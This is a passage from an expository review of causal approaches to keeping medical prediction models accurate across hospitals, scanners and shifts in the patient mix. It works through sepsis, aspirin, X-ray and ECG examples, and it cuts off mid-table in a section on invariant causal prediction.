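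*Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) argues that most machine-learning tasks infer causes from effects. Most diagnostic models do this, and for scans, Castro and colleagues' editing question helps to establish the causal direction. Many clinical models use both causes and effects of the outcome as inputs, along with variables that only share a cause with it. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore look for a subset of the inputs for which P(Y|X) is stable, rather than requiring it to be stable for all the inputs together.

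### A worked example

Now add a test to the sepsis example. Doctors at two hospitals order it for 80% of patients with sepsis. Hospital A, the source, also orders it for 10% of patients without sepsis, and hospital B, the target, for 60%. Nothing else differs, and the doctors' decision to order the test depends only on sepsis and the hospital's habits:

sign ← sepsis → test order ← hospital

A model that uses both inputs and trains on plenty of data from A will learn the true risks there:

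| Sign | Test ordered | Risk at A, which the model learns | True risk at B | Share of B's patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 76% | 34% | 16% |
| No | Yes | 25% | 5% | 46% |
| Yes | No | 8% | 16% | 9% |
| No | No | 1% | 2% | 29% |

At hospital B, the model predicts an average sepsis risk of 25%, although only 10% of patients have sepsis. The test order is a collider, so using it as a predictor opens the path from the hospital to sepsis. A model that uses only the sign leaves that path blocked, and it correctly predicts a risk of 28% for patients with the sign and 4% for those without it at both hospitals.

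The Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted risk, shows how much this matters. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and test order, trained at A | 0.050 | 0.124 |
| Sign only | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| 10% for everyone | 0.090 | 0.090 |

At B, the model with both inputs does worse than one that gives every patient the same risk. Its AUROC falls from 0.915 to 0.74, but that is just below the 0.75 of the sign alone, so most of the harm is to calibration. Retraining with both inputs at B would lower the Brier score to 0.077, only slightly better than the sign alone, because an order at B carries little information about sepsis.

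The sign is stable even though it is a symptom, because stability depends on where the arrows from the hospital point. A developer who allowed only causes as inputs would have none in this example and would have to predict 10% for everyone. The evidence from real data on this question is part of a larger dispute, but *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found that adding anti-causal features to causal ones improved predictions in new domains.

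The test order also remains useful if ordering habits differ only a little. At a hospital that tested 20% of patients without sepsis, the model with both inputs would score 0.065, clearly better than the model with the sign alone. The two models perform equally well at about 30%, and above about 37% the model with both inputs does worse than predicting 10% for everyone. A developer who knows that an input is unstable therefore needs to know how much it varies before deciding to leave it out.

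### The worst-case guarantee

The best-known theorem in favour of causal predictors concerns the worst case. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) gives a version for linear models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. It assumes that the inputs include all the outcome's direct causes, and that the inputs' mechanisms may differ at the target hospital in any way and by any amount, while the outcome's own mechanism stays the same. Under these assumptions, the formula with the smallest worst-case squared error uses only the direct causes, weighted by their causal effects.

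Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a more general version, in which any set of inputs with a stable relationship to the outcome can take the place of the causes. The sepsis example shows why this works. If a hospital C orders the test for 80% of all patients, whether or not they have sepsis, an order there carries no information about sepsis. No formula can then beat the best prediction from the sign alone, which scores 0.079. The sign-only model gets that same score at every hospital, so no other formula can have a better worst-case score. The model trained at A with both inputs would score 0.153 at C.

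The general proof uses the same trick. For any target hospital, we can imagine another where the stable inputs have the same relationship to the outcome and all the other inputs are noise. Using those other inputs cannot improve predictions there and may make them worse.

The theorem does not guarantee a small error. If the stable inputs are only weakly related to the outcome, even the model with the lowest worst-case error predicts poorly everywhere. The theorem also depends on three assumptions that may not hold at a hospital.

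#### The inputs include every direct cause

Health records omit many causes of disease. Suppose a model predicts death from age, and the records don't mention frailty. Frail 80-year-olds have a 15% risk and other 80-year-olds have a 5% risk. If 30% of 80-year-olds are frail at the source hospital and 60% at the target hospital, the average risk for 80-year-olds is 8% at the source and 11% at the target. P(death | age) therefore differs between the hospitals, even though age influences the risk of death and the effects of age and frailty are the same at both.

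A developer can't easily use medical knowledge to rule out that another important cause of death varies between hospitals among people of the same age. Knowing that age is a cause of death is much easier.

#### The outcome's mechanism stays the same

This premise fails for a prognosis if the target hospital treats patients better or worse than the source hospital, unless the inputs capture the treatment. It can also fail because a model predicts the recorded outcome, and hospitals differ widely in how often they code sepsis correctly. In the causal graph, this difference is an arrow directly from the hospital to the recorded outcome, which no choice of inputs can block.

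Developers with data from several source hospitals can test whether a relationship is stable among them, but not whether it will also hold at a target hospital whose outcomes they haven't seen. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that nothing of substance can be proved about an unseen environment without assuming that the relationship holds there too.

#### The inputs may change in any way

Hospitals do not change their habits arbitrarily. A hospital might order lactate tests for half of its patients or a tenth of them, but it is unlikely to order them mainly for the healthy. If real changes are milder than the theorem allows, the causal predictor remains safe, but the developer has given up accuracy to guard against changes that do not occur.

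### How much stability costs

Subbaswamy and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy in a simulation with one unstable arrow. They varied the arrow's strength at random around its training value of 5. The ordinary predictor had the lower average error when the standard deviation was below 3.1, but its worst error was always larger than the stable predictor's.

They found the same pattern in real data on hourly bicycle hire, treating each season as an environment. In new seasons, a model with all the inputs had an average squared error of 51, and a model with only humidity and wind speed, the inputs that appeared stable, had 58. The full model's errors varied more, over a range of 105 compared with 35 for the smaller model. The smaller model had the higher average error even though the researchers had chosen its inputs using data from all four seasons, which should have helped it.

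Stable predictors can also give lower error on average. In an example from Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, one input is an effect of the outcome, and the strength of this effect varies between environments. If the strength averages zero, so that the input is as likely to rise as to fall with the outcome, leaving the input out gives a lower average error. If the average is not zero, leaving it out is only sure to lower the average error when the strength varies enough. Doctors nearly everywhere order more tests for sicker patients, so the average strength for test orders is well above zero, and leaving them out is harder to justify unless hospitals differ a great deal.

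### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed anchor regression as a compromise between ordinary regression and the causal formula. It requires an anchor, a variable that explains some of the differences in the data and that no other variable influences. If the anchor is the hospital, the method chooses the formula that minimises

(squared error around each hospital's mean error) + γ × (squared mean error of each hospital)

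with both terms averaged over patients. The mean error is positive at a hospital where the formula's predictions are too low overall, and negative where they are too high. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is the same as ordinary regression. A larger γ puts more pressure on the formula to be right on average at every hospital. As γ grows without limit, the result approaches the causal formula, provided that the hospital affects the outcome only through the inputs.

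In a linear model, this penalised error provably equals the largest error under shifts of limited size in the same directions as the differences between the source hospitals. γ limits the squared size of these shifts, so a developer can choose γ according to how different the target hospital might be.

One of their examples makes the compromise visible. In hospital terms, frailty, which nobody records, raises both a laboratory value and the outcome:

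laboratory value = hospital's shift + frailty + noise

outcome = laboratory value + 2 × frailty + noise

Frailty and both noise terms have variance 1. The shift is −1 at one source hospital and +1 at the other. From these equations one can calculate the mean squared error at target hospitals with other shifts:

| Formula | Weight on the laboratory value | Shift 0 | Shift 1 | Shift 1.8 | Shift 5 |
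|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Causal formula | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Ordinary regression gives the laboratory value more weight than its causal effect justifies, because the value also indicates frailty. The extra weight improves predictions as long as a high value usually means a frail patient, but it worsens them once the target hospital's values are high for some other reason. The causal formula doesn't use the value as a sign of frailty, so its error stays the same however large the shift. That error is the lowest of the three only at shifts above about 3.5.

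The causal formula can also do badly under large shifts. In another simulation, the hidden variable itself shifted, as it would if the target hospital's patients were frailer. The causal formula then did worse than ordinary regression and anchor regression at every size of shift, because it did not use the input as a clue to the hidden variable.

Anchor regression does not protect against kinds of difference that are absent among the source hospitals. If they all use the same brand of scanner, for instance, no value of γ will make the model robust to another brand. The hospital is also an imperfect anchor. The theory assumes that nothing influences the anchor, but doctors refer very ill patients to large centres, so illness influences which hospital a patient's data come from.

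### Three levels of stable prediction

The rule for choosing inputs often discards too much. In the sepsis example, a model that leaves out the test order must also leave out the test result, because only tested patients have a result. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) describes three ways to make a prediction stable, which differ in how precisely they remove the unstable arrow from the graph.

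| Level | Method | What it removes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conditioning | Leave out certain inputs | All information that passes through them | The graph and the source data |
| 2: intervening | Calculate the risk as if someone had set the unstable variable from outside | All arrows into that variable | Also that hidden common causes don't prevent the calculation |
| 3: counterfactual | Calculate what the variable would have been if one of its causes had been different | One arrow | Also assumptions about the form of the mechanism |

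Suppose the test finds a high lactate level in 60% of patients with sepsis and 15% of those without, so a high result multiplies the odds of sepsis by 4. A patient has the sign and a high result, and her odds of sepsis before any evidence are 1:9. At level 1, the model may use only the sign, which multiplies the odds by 3.5, and it predicts a risk of 28%. At level 2, it may also use the result, as long as it does not treat the fact that the test was ordered as a clue, and it predicts 61%. An ordinary model trained at hospital A would also multiply the odds by 8 because the test was ordered, and predict 93%.

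The patient's true risk is 93% at A and 67% at B. The level 2 prediction is 61% everywhere, which is too low at both hospitals but would be correct at one that ordered the test without regard to illness. A stable prediction is therefore not necessarily calibrated, though here 61% is much closer to the truth at B than either alternative. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, prove that intervening finds a stable relationship in strictly more situations than choosing inputs does, and provide an algorithm for it.

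Level 3 is useful when only one of several arrows into a variable is unstable. It keeps the most information but requires the most knowledge. Experiments can test the effect of setting a variable from outside, but they generally cannot fully test what would have happened to the same patient without the disease.

For a bounded measure of error such as the Brier score, Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that some level 3 prediction has the smallest worst-case error, and that level 2 predictions generally do not. This is compatible with the theorem that favours causal predictors, because the two results make different assumptions about the target hospital. The causal theorem allows the mechanisms of all the inputs to change there, whereas Subbaswamy and colleagues allow only one to change, so a model can still rely on the others.

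The researchers tested the levels on 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, 2.3% of which involved sepsis. The inputs were age, sex, vital signs, lactate results and whether doctors had ordered the lactate test. They then reweighted the test patients to simulate hospitals with other ordering habits. All three stable models beat the ordinary model at simulated hospitals where sepsis lowered the odds of an order or raised them by a factor of less than about 2.7. The level 3 model had the best worst-case Brier score by a small margin, but the level 2 model may have been better on average. On log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the level 3 model was worse than the level 2 model at all the simulated hospitals.

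This experiment confirms that the methods behave as the theory predicts when its assumptions hold. The researchers changed only the mechanism they had marked as unstable, so the experiment can't show whether real hospitals differ in this way. They also ended sepsis patients' records at onset and other patients' records at discharge. This is the information leak described earlier, and it may have distorted the link between sepsis and test orders.

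The guarantee holds only if the graph is correct, as Subbaswamy and colleagues acknowledge. If nurses at hospital B counted breaths differently, the graph would need an arrow from the hospital to the sign, and the sign-only model would be unstable too. When developers are unsure of the graph, they can look for a prediction that is stable in every graph compatible with the data, though there may not be one.

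### Whether a robust system must know the causes

All these methods use causal knowledge to build a robust model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves, conversely, that an agent that does well enough under a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of the data-generating process, however its developers trained it. An agent here is any system that chooses decisions to achieve a goal, which includes a prediction model.

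Regret is the difference between the agent's performance and the best possible performance in the same environment. The shifts are interventions, or mixtures of interventions, on any variables that matter to the goal, including ones the agent can't see. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. If it has no regret under any of these shifts, an observer could reconstruct the whole causal graph and all its probabilities from the agent's decisions alone. If it has a little regret, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. The only exceptions to the theorem are finely tuned combinations of probabilities.

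A simplified case shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose a doctor treats a whole group of patients if their risk of infection is above 4%. An observer tells her that a preventive drug has protected some share of the group, and she stops treating when this share passes 60%. At that point 40% of the original risk equals 4%, so she must have put the original risk at 10%. By asking about interventions on other variables, the observer can work out how those variables affect one another. Richens and Everitt tested a procedure of this kind on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables and examined how its errors depended on the agent's regret.

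The theorem concerns systems that use unstable inputs and adapt to each hospital, which is a more ambitious goal than leaving those inputs out. It therefore gives less support for using only causal features than it may seem to. In the worked example, the sign-only model is stable but has considerable regret at hospital A, where it scores 0.079 when 0.050 is possible. To have low regret at both hospitals, an agent would have to predict 76% for a patient with the sign and a test order at A, and 34% for the same patient at B, which requires knowing how doctors at each hospital order tests.

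Richens and Everitt's result also assumes robustness to interventions on every relevant variable. A sepsis model that works at twenty similar hospitals has not been tested under all of these interventions, so it need not contain a full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much. They also don't count selection bias or a change in the set of variables as interventions, so even a perfect causal model comes with no guarantee under a new admission policy that changes which patients are in the data.

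The proofs also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This holds for a prediction that nobody acts on, but not for a sepsis alert, which is meant to change the patient's treatment. Richens and Everitt expect their results to extend to such cases. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem about agents that pursue goals, but it also proves that an agent can be optimal for immediate results without learning how its actions change the world.

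No algorithm can guarantee low regret under all these shifts if its data don't determine the causal structure. Records of a single finding and a disease at one hospital usually can't show which causes the other. When the finding becomes more common at the target hospital, the right prediction may be the old 28% or the new 47%, depending on the direction of causation. A larger sample from the source hospital wouldn't reveal that direction, so the developer needs medical knowledge, an experiment, further assumptions or data from other hospitals.

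## Models built from knowledge of the process

The records of one hospital often can't show how its data arise, but the people who work there may know. A doctor may know that clinics differ in which patients they give aspirin to, and an engineer may know that a new scanner produces sharper images. Several methods build such knowledge into a model. Researchers have tested them on shifts, which are differences between the training data and the test data. Some shifts were real, such as a different scanner. Others were simulated with invented patients, or induced by selecting real patients to make the two sets of data differ.

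### Removing an unstable mechanism

Graph surgery, which Subbaswamy and colleagues developed, is meant for developers who know which mechanism will differ between hospitals but not how it will differ. Their example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use:

hospital → aspirin ← smoking → lung cancer

aspirin → chest pain ← lung cancer

Doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease, but some hospitals do so more readily than others, and nobody has recorded who smokes. Aspirin is a collider because both smoking and the hospital affect who gets it, and chest pain is one of aspirin's effects, so under the stability rule the model can't use either as an input. If developers can only choose which inputs to keep, they have to predict the average risk for every patient.

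Graph surgery keeps both inputs by intervening on aspirin (level 2 in the earlier comparison), which deletes only the arrows into it:

risk of cancer ∝ P(cancer) × P(chest pain | cancer, aspirin)

Neither term depends on prescribing habits. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of the patients smoke, and that 16% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers have lung cancer. The source hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, while the target hospital gives it to half of each group. Among patients with cancer, 80% of those not given aspirin have chest pain, compared with 60% of those given it. Among patients without cancer, the figures are 20% and 10%.

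| Patient | Ordinary model from the source | Graph surgery | True risk at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, aspirin | 49% | 40% | 40% |
| Pain, no aspirin | 21% | 31% | 31% |
| No pain, aspirin | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| No pain, no aspirin | 2% | 3% | 3% |

The ordinary model treats aspirin as a sign of smoking, which it no longer is at the target hospital. Graph surgery uses aspirin only to interpret the pain, since pain that persists despite aspirin is more worrying. Its predictions are exactly right here because the target hospital prescribes aspirin without regard to smoking. At a hospital with a different prescribing policy, it would make the same predictions, but they would be somewhat inaccurate. If the records included smoking, an ordinary model that used smoking, aspirin and pain would be stable, and graph surgery would be unnecessary.

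The full procedure has four steps:

1. Draw the causal graph, with a shift variable pointing to every mechanism that may differ between hospitals.
2. Mark the recorded variables that those mechanisms produce.
3. For each possible subset of the other inputs, check whether the source data determine the risk under an intervention on the marked variables. An existing algorithm does this and returns a formula if there is one.
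4. Fit all the formulas found, with any type of model, and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out source patients.

If step 3 produces no formula, no stable predictor of this kind exists, and the procedure reports a failure. The search can also be slow, because 20 unmarked inputs have more than a million subsets to check.

Graph surgery still works if the hospital affects the outcome directly, a case in which no choice of inputs gives a stable model. The formula then drops P(cancer) and keeps only P(chest pain | cancer, aspirin). This amounts to assuming a 50% chance of cancer before considering the symptoms, so a patient with pain despite aspirin would get a risk of 86% instead of 40%. The prediction is stable, but it can't be used as a probability unless the target hospital adds its own prevalence.

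Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated patients from the aspirin graph and varied how strongly smoking affected prescriptions. As the test hospital became less like the source hospitals, the error of ordinary regression rose quickly, while the error of graph surgery stayed roughly constant. Ordinary regression was better when the test hospital was similar to the source hospitals.

The researchers' only test on a real shift used 17,379 hourly records of bicycle hire, with seasons in place of hospitals. Graph surgery had the lowest squared error in three of eight tests. Its average error across all eight was 34.7, compared with 33.9 for ordinary regression and 33.5 for anchor regression. Its worst result was also worse than ordinary regression's (54.8 compared with 47.7), although the method is designed to prevent unexpectedly large errors. The researchers had to guess the graph and may have guessed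 wrong. The later experiment on sepsis in emergency patients used hospital records but simulated the differences in test ordering.

### Predicting the risk without treatment

A developer can use a counterfactual risk model for problems like that of the pneumonia patients with asthma. Such a model predicts the outcome under a specified treatment instead of under the hospital's usual policy.

Suppose patients with a certain blood pressure have a 40% risk of deteriorating without a drug and a 20% risk with it. Then 25% will deteriorate at a hospital that treats three quarters of them, and 35% at one that treats a quarter. A standard model trained on data from one of these hospitals learns that hospital's figure. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know the risk without the drug, 40%, which is the same at both hospitals.

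Schulam and Saria estimate this risk with a model that describes each patient's measurements as a curve over time and gives each treatment its own effect on the curve. They predict the untreated risk by extending the curve, assuming no further treatments. The standard model in their comparison uses the same kind of curve but averages over the treatments that followed.

The method assumes that the doctors' choice of treatment did not depend on anything unrecorded that also predicts the outcome. Suppose half of the patients in the example look ill and have an untreated risk of 60%, while the other half look well and have an untreated risk of 20%. If the doctors treat exactly those who look ill, and nobody records how patients look, only 20% of the untreated patients will deteriorate, so a counterfactual model will estimate the average untreated risk at 20% when it is really 40%. The method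 also assumes that the timing of measurements does not depend on such unrecorded information, which is doubtful in hospitals where doctors order extra tests when they are worried. No statistical test on the records can confirm these assumptions.

In the simulation described earlier, both treatment policies satisfied these assumptions. The researchers also tried a third policy that did not, and compared the standard model with the counterfactual one:

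| Policy in the training data | AUROC, standard model | AUROC, counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.853 | 0.872 |
| B | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| C, which breaks the assumptions | 0.806 | 0.829 |

Between policies A and B, the counterfactual model's risk scores changed by an average of only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under policy C, which violated the model's assumptions, they differed from those under A by an average of 0.128. Its ranking of patients changed even more than the standard model's did (the rank correlation between A and C was 0.562, compared with 0.640 for the standard model). The counterfactual model was still the more accurate of the two under policy C, but it was no longer stable.

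Schulam and Saria also fitted the model to records of 428 intensive care patients with signs of kidney failure, to predict how dialysis would affect their creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Over 24 hours, the model's average error was 0.39, and a similar model that ignored treatment had an average error 0.07 higher. Both figures are for predictions about treatments the patients received. The researchers could only judge by eye whether predictions for other treatments were plausible. They did not test the model at a second hospital, where they would have had the same difficulty.

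### Undoing selection

Admission policies cause a different problem, because some patients are missing from the data. Inverse probability weighting counts each admitted patient 1/p times, where p is the probability that the hospital admits a patient like her. In the earlier example of heart failure and asthma, this meant counting some of the strict hospital's patients ten times.

To estimate p, a developer needs data on the characteristics of people who were not admitted, but not on their later outcomes. Records of emergency visits that ended in discharge could supply some of this data, although they leave out people who never came to the hospital. *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018), a forerunner of graph surgery, cites work on when researchers can calculate causal effects without such external data.

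The records must also include the reasons for admission, such as the severity of the heart failure. A developer who knows the severity could make it an input instead of weighting, so weighting is most useful when the information exists for the training patients but won't be available when doctors use the model. For instance, researchers might have graded the severity from old charts, which takes too long in daily practice.

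Weighting also makes estimates less precise. In the example, 120 of the strict hospital's 920 patients counted ten times and the rest once. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 2,000² ÷ 12,800, or about 313. The weighted data are roughly as informative as 313 patients drawn at random from the population. Butler and colleagues' example was hypothetical, so it can't show how much weighting would help with real records.

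### Suppressing a known shortcut

*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) showed that the same idea can make an image model rely less on a shortcut. Someone must name the shortcut and label it in every training image, but the model doesn't need the label after training. The method assumes that the shortcut and the disease are associated without either causing the other, and that the image contains enough information about the disease to make the shortcut unnecessary.

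For their medical test, they took chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, and left out most of the women without pneumonia. Sex then became a strong predictor of the diagnosis. They gave each X-ray the weight P(y) × P(v) ÷ P(y,v), where y is the diagnosis and v is the patient's sex. From the proportions they report, one can work out the effect per 1,000 X-rays:

| | X-rays | Weight | Weighted total |
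|---|---|---|---|
| Women with pneumonia | 225 | 0.33 | 75 |
| Women without | 25 | 7 | 175 |
| Men with pneumonia | 75 | 3 | 225 |
| Men without | 675 | 0.78 | 525 |

After weighting, 30% of each sex has pneumonia, so sex no longer helps to predict it. Zech and colleagues similarly sampled two hospitals so that pneumonia was equally common in both. However, the model now depends heavily on 25 X-rays of healthy women, and chance features of those images could distort its predictions.

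The researchers therefore added a penalty. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before it makes a prediction, and the penalty grows with the difference between the distributions of these numbers for men and for women. The data must be weighted first because 90% of the women and 10% of the men in the unweighted data have pneumonia, so any numbers that describe pneumonia well must differ between the sexes. Penalizing that difference would suppress signs of the disease along with signs of sex. Weighting avoids this problem by giving both sexes the same rate of pneumonia.

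They tested the models on X-rays with the same link between sex and pneumonia as in training, and on X-rays without the link:

| Training | AUROC with the link | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weighting only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combination did best once the link was gone, but its improvement over standard training, from 0.62 to 0.75, probably overstates the benefit. A rule that used only the patient's sex would score about 0.86 in the first column, so standard training did not fully exploit the shortcut. Its results also varied a lot over the five runs. The gain of 0.06 over weighting alone is a fairer measure.

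The best model also seems to have still relied partly on the shortcut. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 with the link to 0.75 without it, whereas under the researchers' assumptions, a model that ignored sex would have the same AUROC in both cases.

Makar and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the shortcut beforehand. It also needs at least a few images of every combination of label and shortcut. The COVID-19 dataset that DeGrave and colleagues studied had no positive images from the collection that supplied the negative ones, so weighting could not have separated the disease from the source of the image.

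Another approach edits the shortcut out of the image. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) places two small networks in front of the classifier. One marks a region of the image, and the other paints a replacement for it:

edited image = mask × replacement + (1 − mask) × original

Training rewards these networks for making the classifier worse while changing the image as little as possible. They have limited capacity, so they should be able to remove only simple features, such as a marker in a corner. The developer doesn't have to name the shortcut but must assume that it is simpler than the signs of disease. If a disease showed up as a small bright spot, the networks might well remove it.

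*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) applies editing to text at prediction time. In its example, a model infers people's occupations from their biographies, using gender as a shortcut. A language model rewrites only the names and pronouns. This method works only if the shortcut is known and can be edited without changing anything else, which is easier with a pronoun than with the sharpness of an X-ray.

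### Correcting for a scanner

Some corrections require only an understanding of how a piece of equipment changes the data, not a causal graph. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) addresses the case where a new scanner shifts a model's scores, so that the alert threshold is wrong even though the AUROC is almost unchanged.

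The method matches percentiles of the model's scores between scanners. The developer records the model's scores on a reference set from the original scanner, then runs the model on images from the new scanner, which need no diagnoses. If 5% of the reference images score above 0.4 and 5% of the new images score above 0.6, the correction turns a score of 0.6 into 0.4, so doctors can keep the original threshold. About 250 new screening cases, which a screening centre can collect in days, were enough for good results.

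The researchers trained a model to detect breast cancer and set its threshold on images from a British site with a Hologic scanner, where sensitivity equalled specificity. They then tested it on three other makes of scanner. They did the same for a model that detects cancer in tissue images, which they tested at two hospitals with different staining methods. The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1:

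| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, IMS Giotto scanner, Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Mammograms, Siemens scanner, UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| Mammograms, GE scanner, UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| Tissue, first new hospital | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| Tissue, second new hospital | 0.859 | 0.863 |

The correction improved the index only at the Hungarian site. At the other sites, the shift in scores had increased one kind of error while reducing the other, so correcting it barely changed the index. At all five sites, the correction largely restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms. This may matter to a screening programme even if the index doesn't change, because false alarms create extra work and missed cancers delay treatment.

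These were real differences between sites, but the Hungarian and British patients differed in more than the scanner used. *A systematic approach to study the effects of acquisition parameters* describes a plan to separate the effects of the scanner from differences between patients by imaging the same samples of breast tissue under different settings. Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a gradual change of scanner and a software update that sharpened the images, and the correction restored the balance in both cases.

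The method assumes that cancer is about equally common at both sites, because it forces the same share of images above the threshold. Suppose a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% is used in a screening programme where 2.5% of images show cancer. It flags 21.5% of images. At a clinic for women with symptoms, where 30% of images show cancer, the same threshold would flag 38% because more of the women have cancer. The correction would treat this increase as a scanner problem and lower the share to 21.5%. If the scores of images with and without cancer follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity would fall to about 57%.

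Roschewitz and colleagues suggest choosing a reference set with the same prevalence as the target site, if it is known. Moffett and colleagues' study of breast masses would have needed such a set, because 46% of the masses were malignant in the Duke test set but only 26% at Emory. The AUROC also fell at Emory, and no correction that preserves how patients are ranked can restore it.

### When the graph is wrong

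A method that removes a shortcut can do harm if the supposed shortcut is a real cause of the disease. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, examine this for variables such as age and body mass index, which affect both the risk of heart disease and the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity:

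hospital → age → heart disease → ECG ← age

If hospitals differ only in their patients' ages, the stability rule requires age as an input, because only age blocks the path from the hospital to the disease. Makar and colleagues assume a graph with no arrow from the extra variable to the disease. If age were that variable, their method would make the model's predictions as independent of age as possible.

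Suppose, for example, that 40% of patients over 75 and 10% of younger patients have heart disease. An ECG sign appears in 70% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it, whatever their age. A quarter of the source hospital's patients are over 75.

At any hospital with these rates, a model with age as an input correctly predicts a 70% risk for patients with the sign who are over 75 and a 28% risk for those who are younger. If the developer weights the data so that age and disease are unrelated, the model predicts 43% for both groups. At a hospital where 90% of patients are over 75, the average risk among patients with the sign is 67%, so this prediction is far too low. Leaving age out would have the same effect.

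Blaas and colleagues simulated a more extreme case, in which a high signal suggested disease in one group of patients and health in the other. A model that used only the signal did worse than random guessing when one group grew from 40% of patients to more than 80%. A model that also used the group as an input matched the best possible model at every mix of the two groups. Makar and colleagues' method sometimes did better than the signal-only model and sometimes worse, and it was generally not robust, even with the most favourable settings the researchers could choose.

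With other numbers in the simulation, the choice of method hardly mattered. When the simulated patients followed the graph that Makar and colleagues assume, the result partly reversed. Adding the group as an input could then make the model less robust than leaving it out, and enforcing independence helped slightly.

The evidence from real ECGs is much weaker. Blaas and colleagues used 21,837 recordings, in which a quarter of the patients were over 74, and created a shift by selecting test sets in which up to 90% were. Adding age as an input slightly improved the results for some diagnoses, particularly heart attacks and conduction disturbances, but not consistently, and it did not lower the AUROC. They did not try enforcing independence on these data, so the evidence that doing so is harmful comes from theory and simulation.

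However, they measured only AUROC and accuracy, which could miss the calibration error in the example above. A model could explain 64% of the variation in age from the ECG alone, so the network may have been using age before it was added as an input.

Blaas and colleagues suggest that developers who have some diagnoses from the target hospital compare how common the disease is at each age with the rates at the source hospital. If the rates match, age belongs among the inputs. In their own experiment the rates could hardly have differed, because they had selected the test patients by age. Two real hospitals may well differ in both their patients' ages and the risk at each age, for instance because one receives more referrals, and neither graph fits that case.

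Medical knowledge alone may not be enough to choose the right graph, because the same variable can play different roles in different datasets. Sex was a pure shortcut in the X-ray experiment because the researchers created its link with pneumonia by leaving out healthy women. In ordinary patients, sex may affect the risk of pneumonia, and if it does, suppressing it would discard information useful for prediction.

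### Tests on real changes

Among the studies that introduced these methods, only the one on scanner correction tested its method on patients from other hospitals. Graph surgery was tested on bicycle data, the counterfactual model on simulated patients, and the shortcut method on X-rays selected to create a shift.

Abdelsamea and colleagues reviewed more than 82 medical imaging studies that combine causal reasoning with moving models between settings, including changes of scanner, protocol and population. They point out that these studies mostly report ordinary measures of accuracy, which do not directly test the causal claims. It remains largely unverified whether the networks learn causes or just stable correlations. A better result at a new hospital therefore doesn't prove that the causal part of the method was responsible.

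Das and Tan (2026), in *From Signals to Causes*, describe a medical image as a signal from the disease that passes through a channel, the scanner, and they want models to recover the signal. They don't test this approach, and they state that their aim is to unify concepts rather than to offer a new algorithm or benchmark. Their equations also leave out any influence of illness on the choice of scanner. That influence was strong at Mount Sinai, where patients too unstable to move had portable X-rays.

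*The silent trial* describes a team that tried to use its knowledge to improve a model after it failed. The model, which reads kidney images, did much worse on new patients in a trial where it ran without affecting their care. The team discussed possible reasons with people from different disciplines and found three differences. The new patients were younger (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% compared with 36%), and the images looked different even after the same preparation. The team added age and side as inputs, as the graph for ECGs would suggest. The AUROC rose slightly, and the other measures did not change. The added inputs could correct for differences in age and side, but not for the changed appearance of the images.

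## Do causal predictors transfer better in real datasets?

Methods that start from a causal graph work only if someone knows which mechanisms will differ at the target hospital. Without that knowledge, a developer with records from several source hospitals can look for relationships that are the same at all of them and hope they also hold at the next one. Researchers have tested several such methods on real data, along with the simpler approach of using only causal features. The results have mostly been disappointing, though a prominent study of causal features did not include a test at a new hospital.

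### Searching for stable relationships

Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, looks for causes by using stability across settings. If the inputs include all the direct causes of the outcome, and those causes produce the outcome in the same way everywhere, the risk given those causes is the same at every hospital. The method tests every possible set of inputs and rejects the sets whose relationship to the outcome differs between the source hospitals. It then reports only the inputs that are in every remaining set.

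In the earlier sepsis example, hospitals A and B differed only in how readily doctors ordered a test. A developer with outcomes from both would find:

| Inputs | Risk of sepsis at A | Risk of sepsis at B | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| Sign | 28% with it, 4% without | 28% with it, 4% without | Yes |
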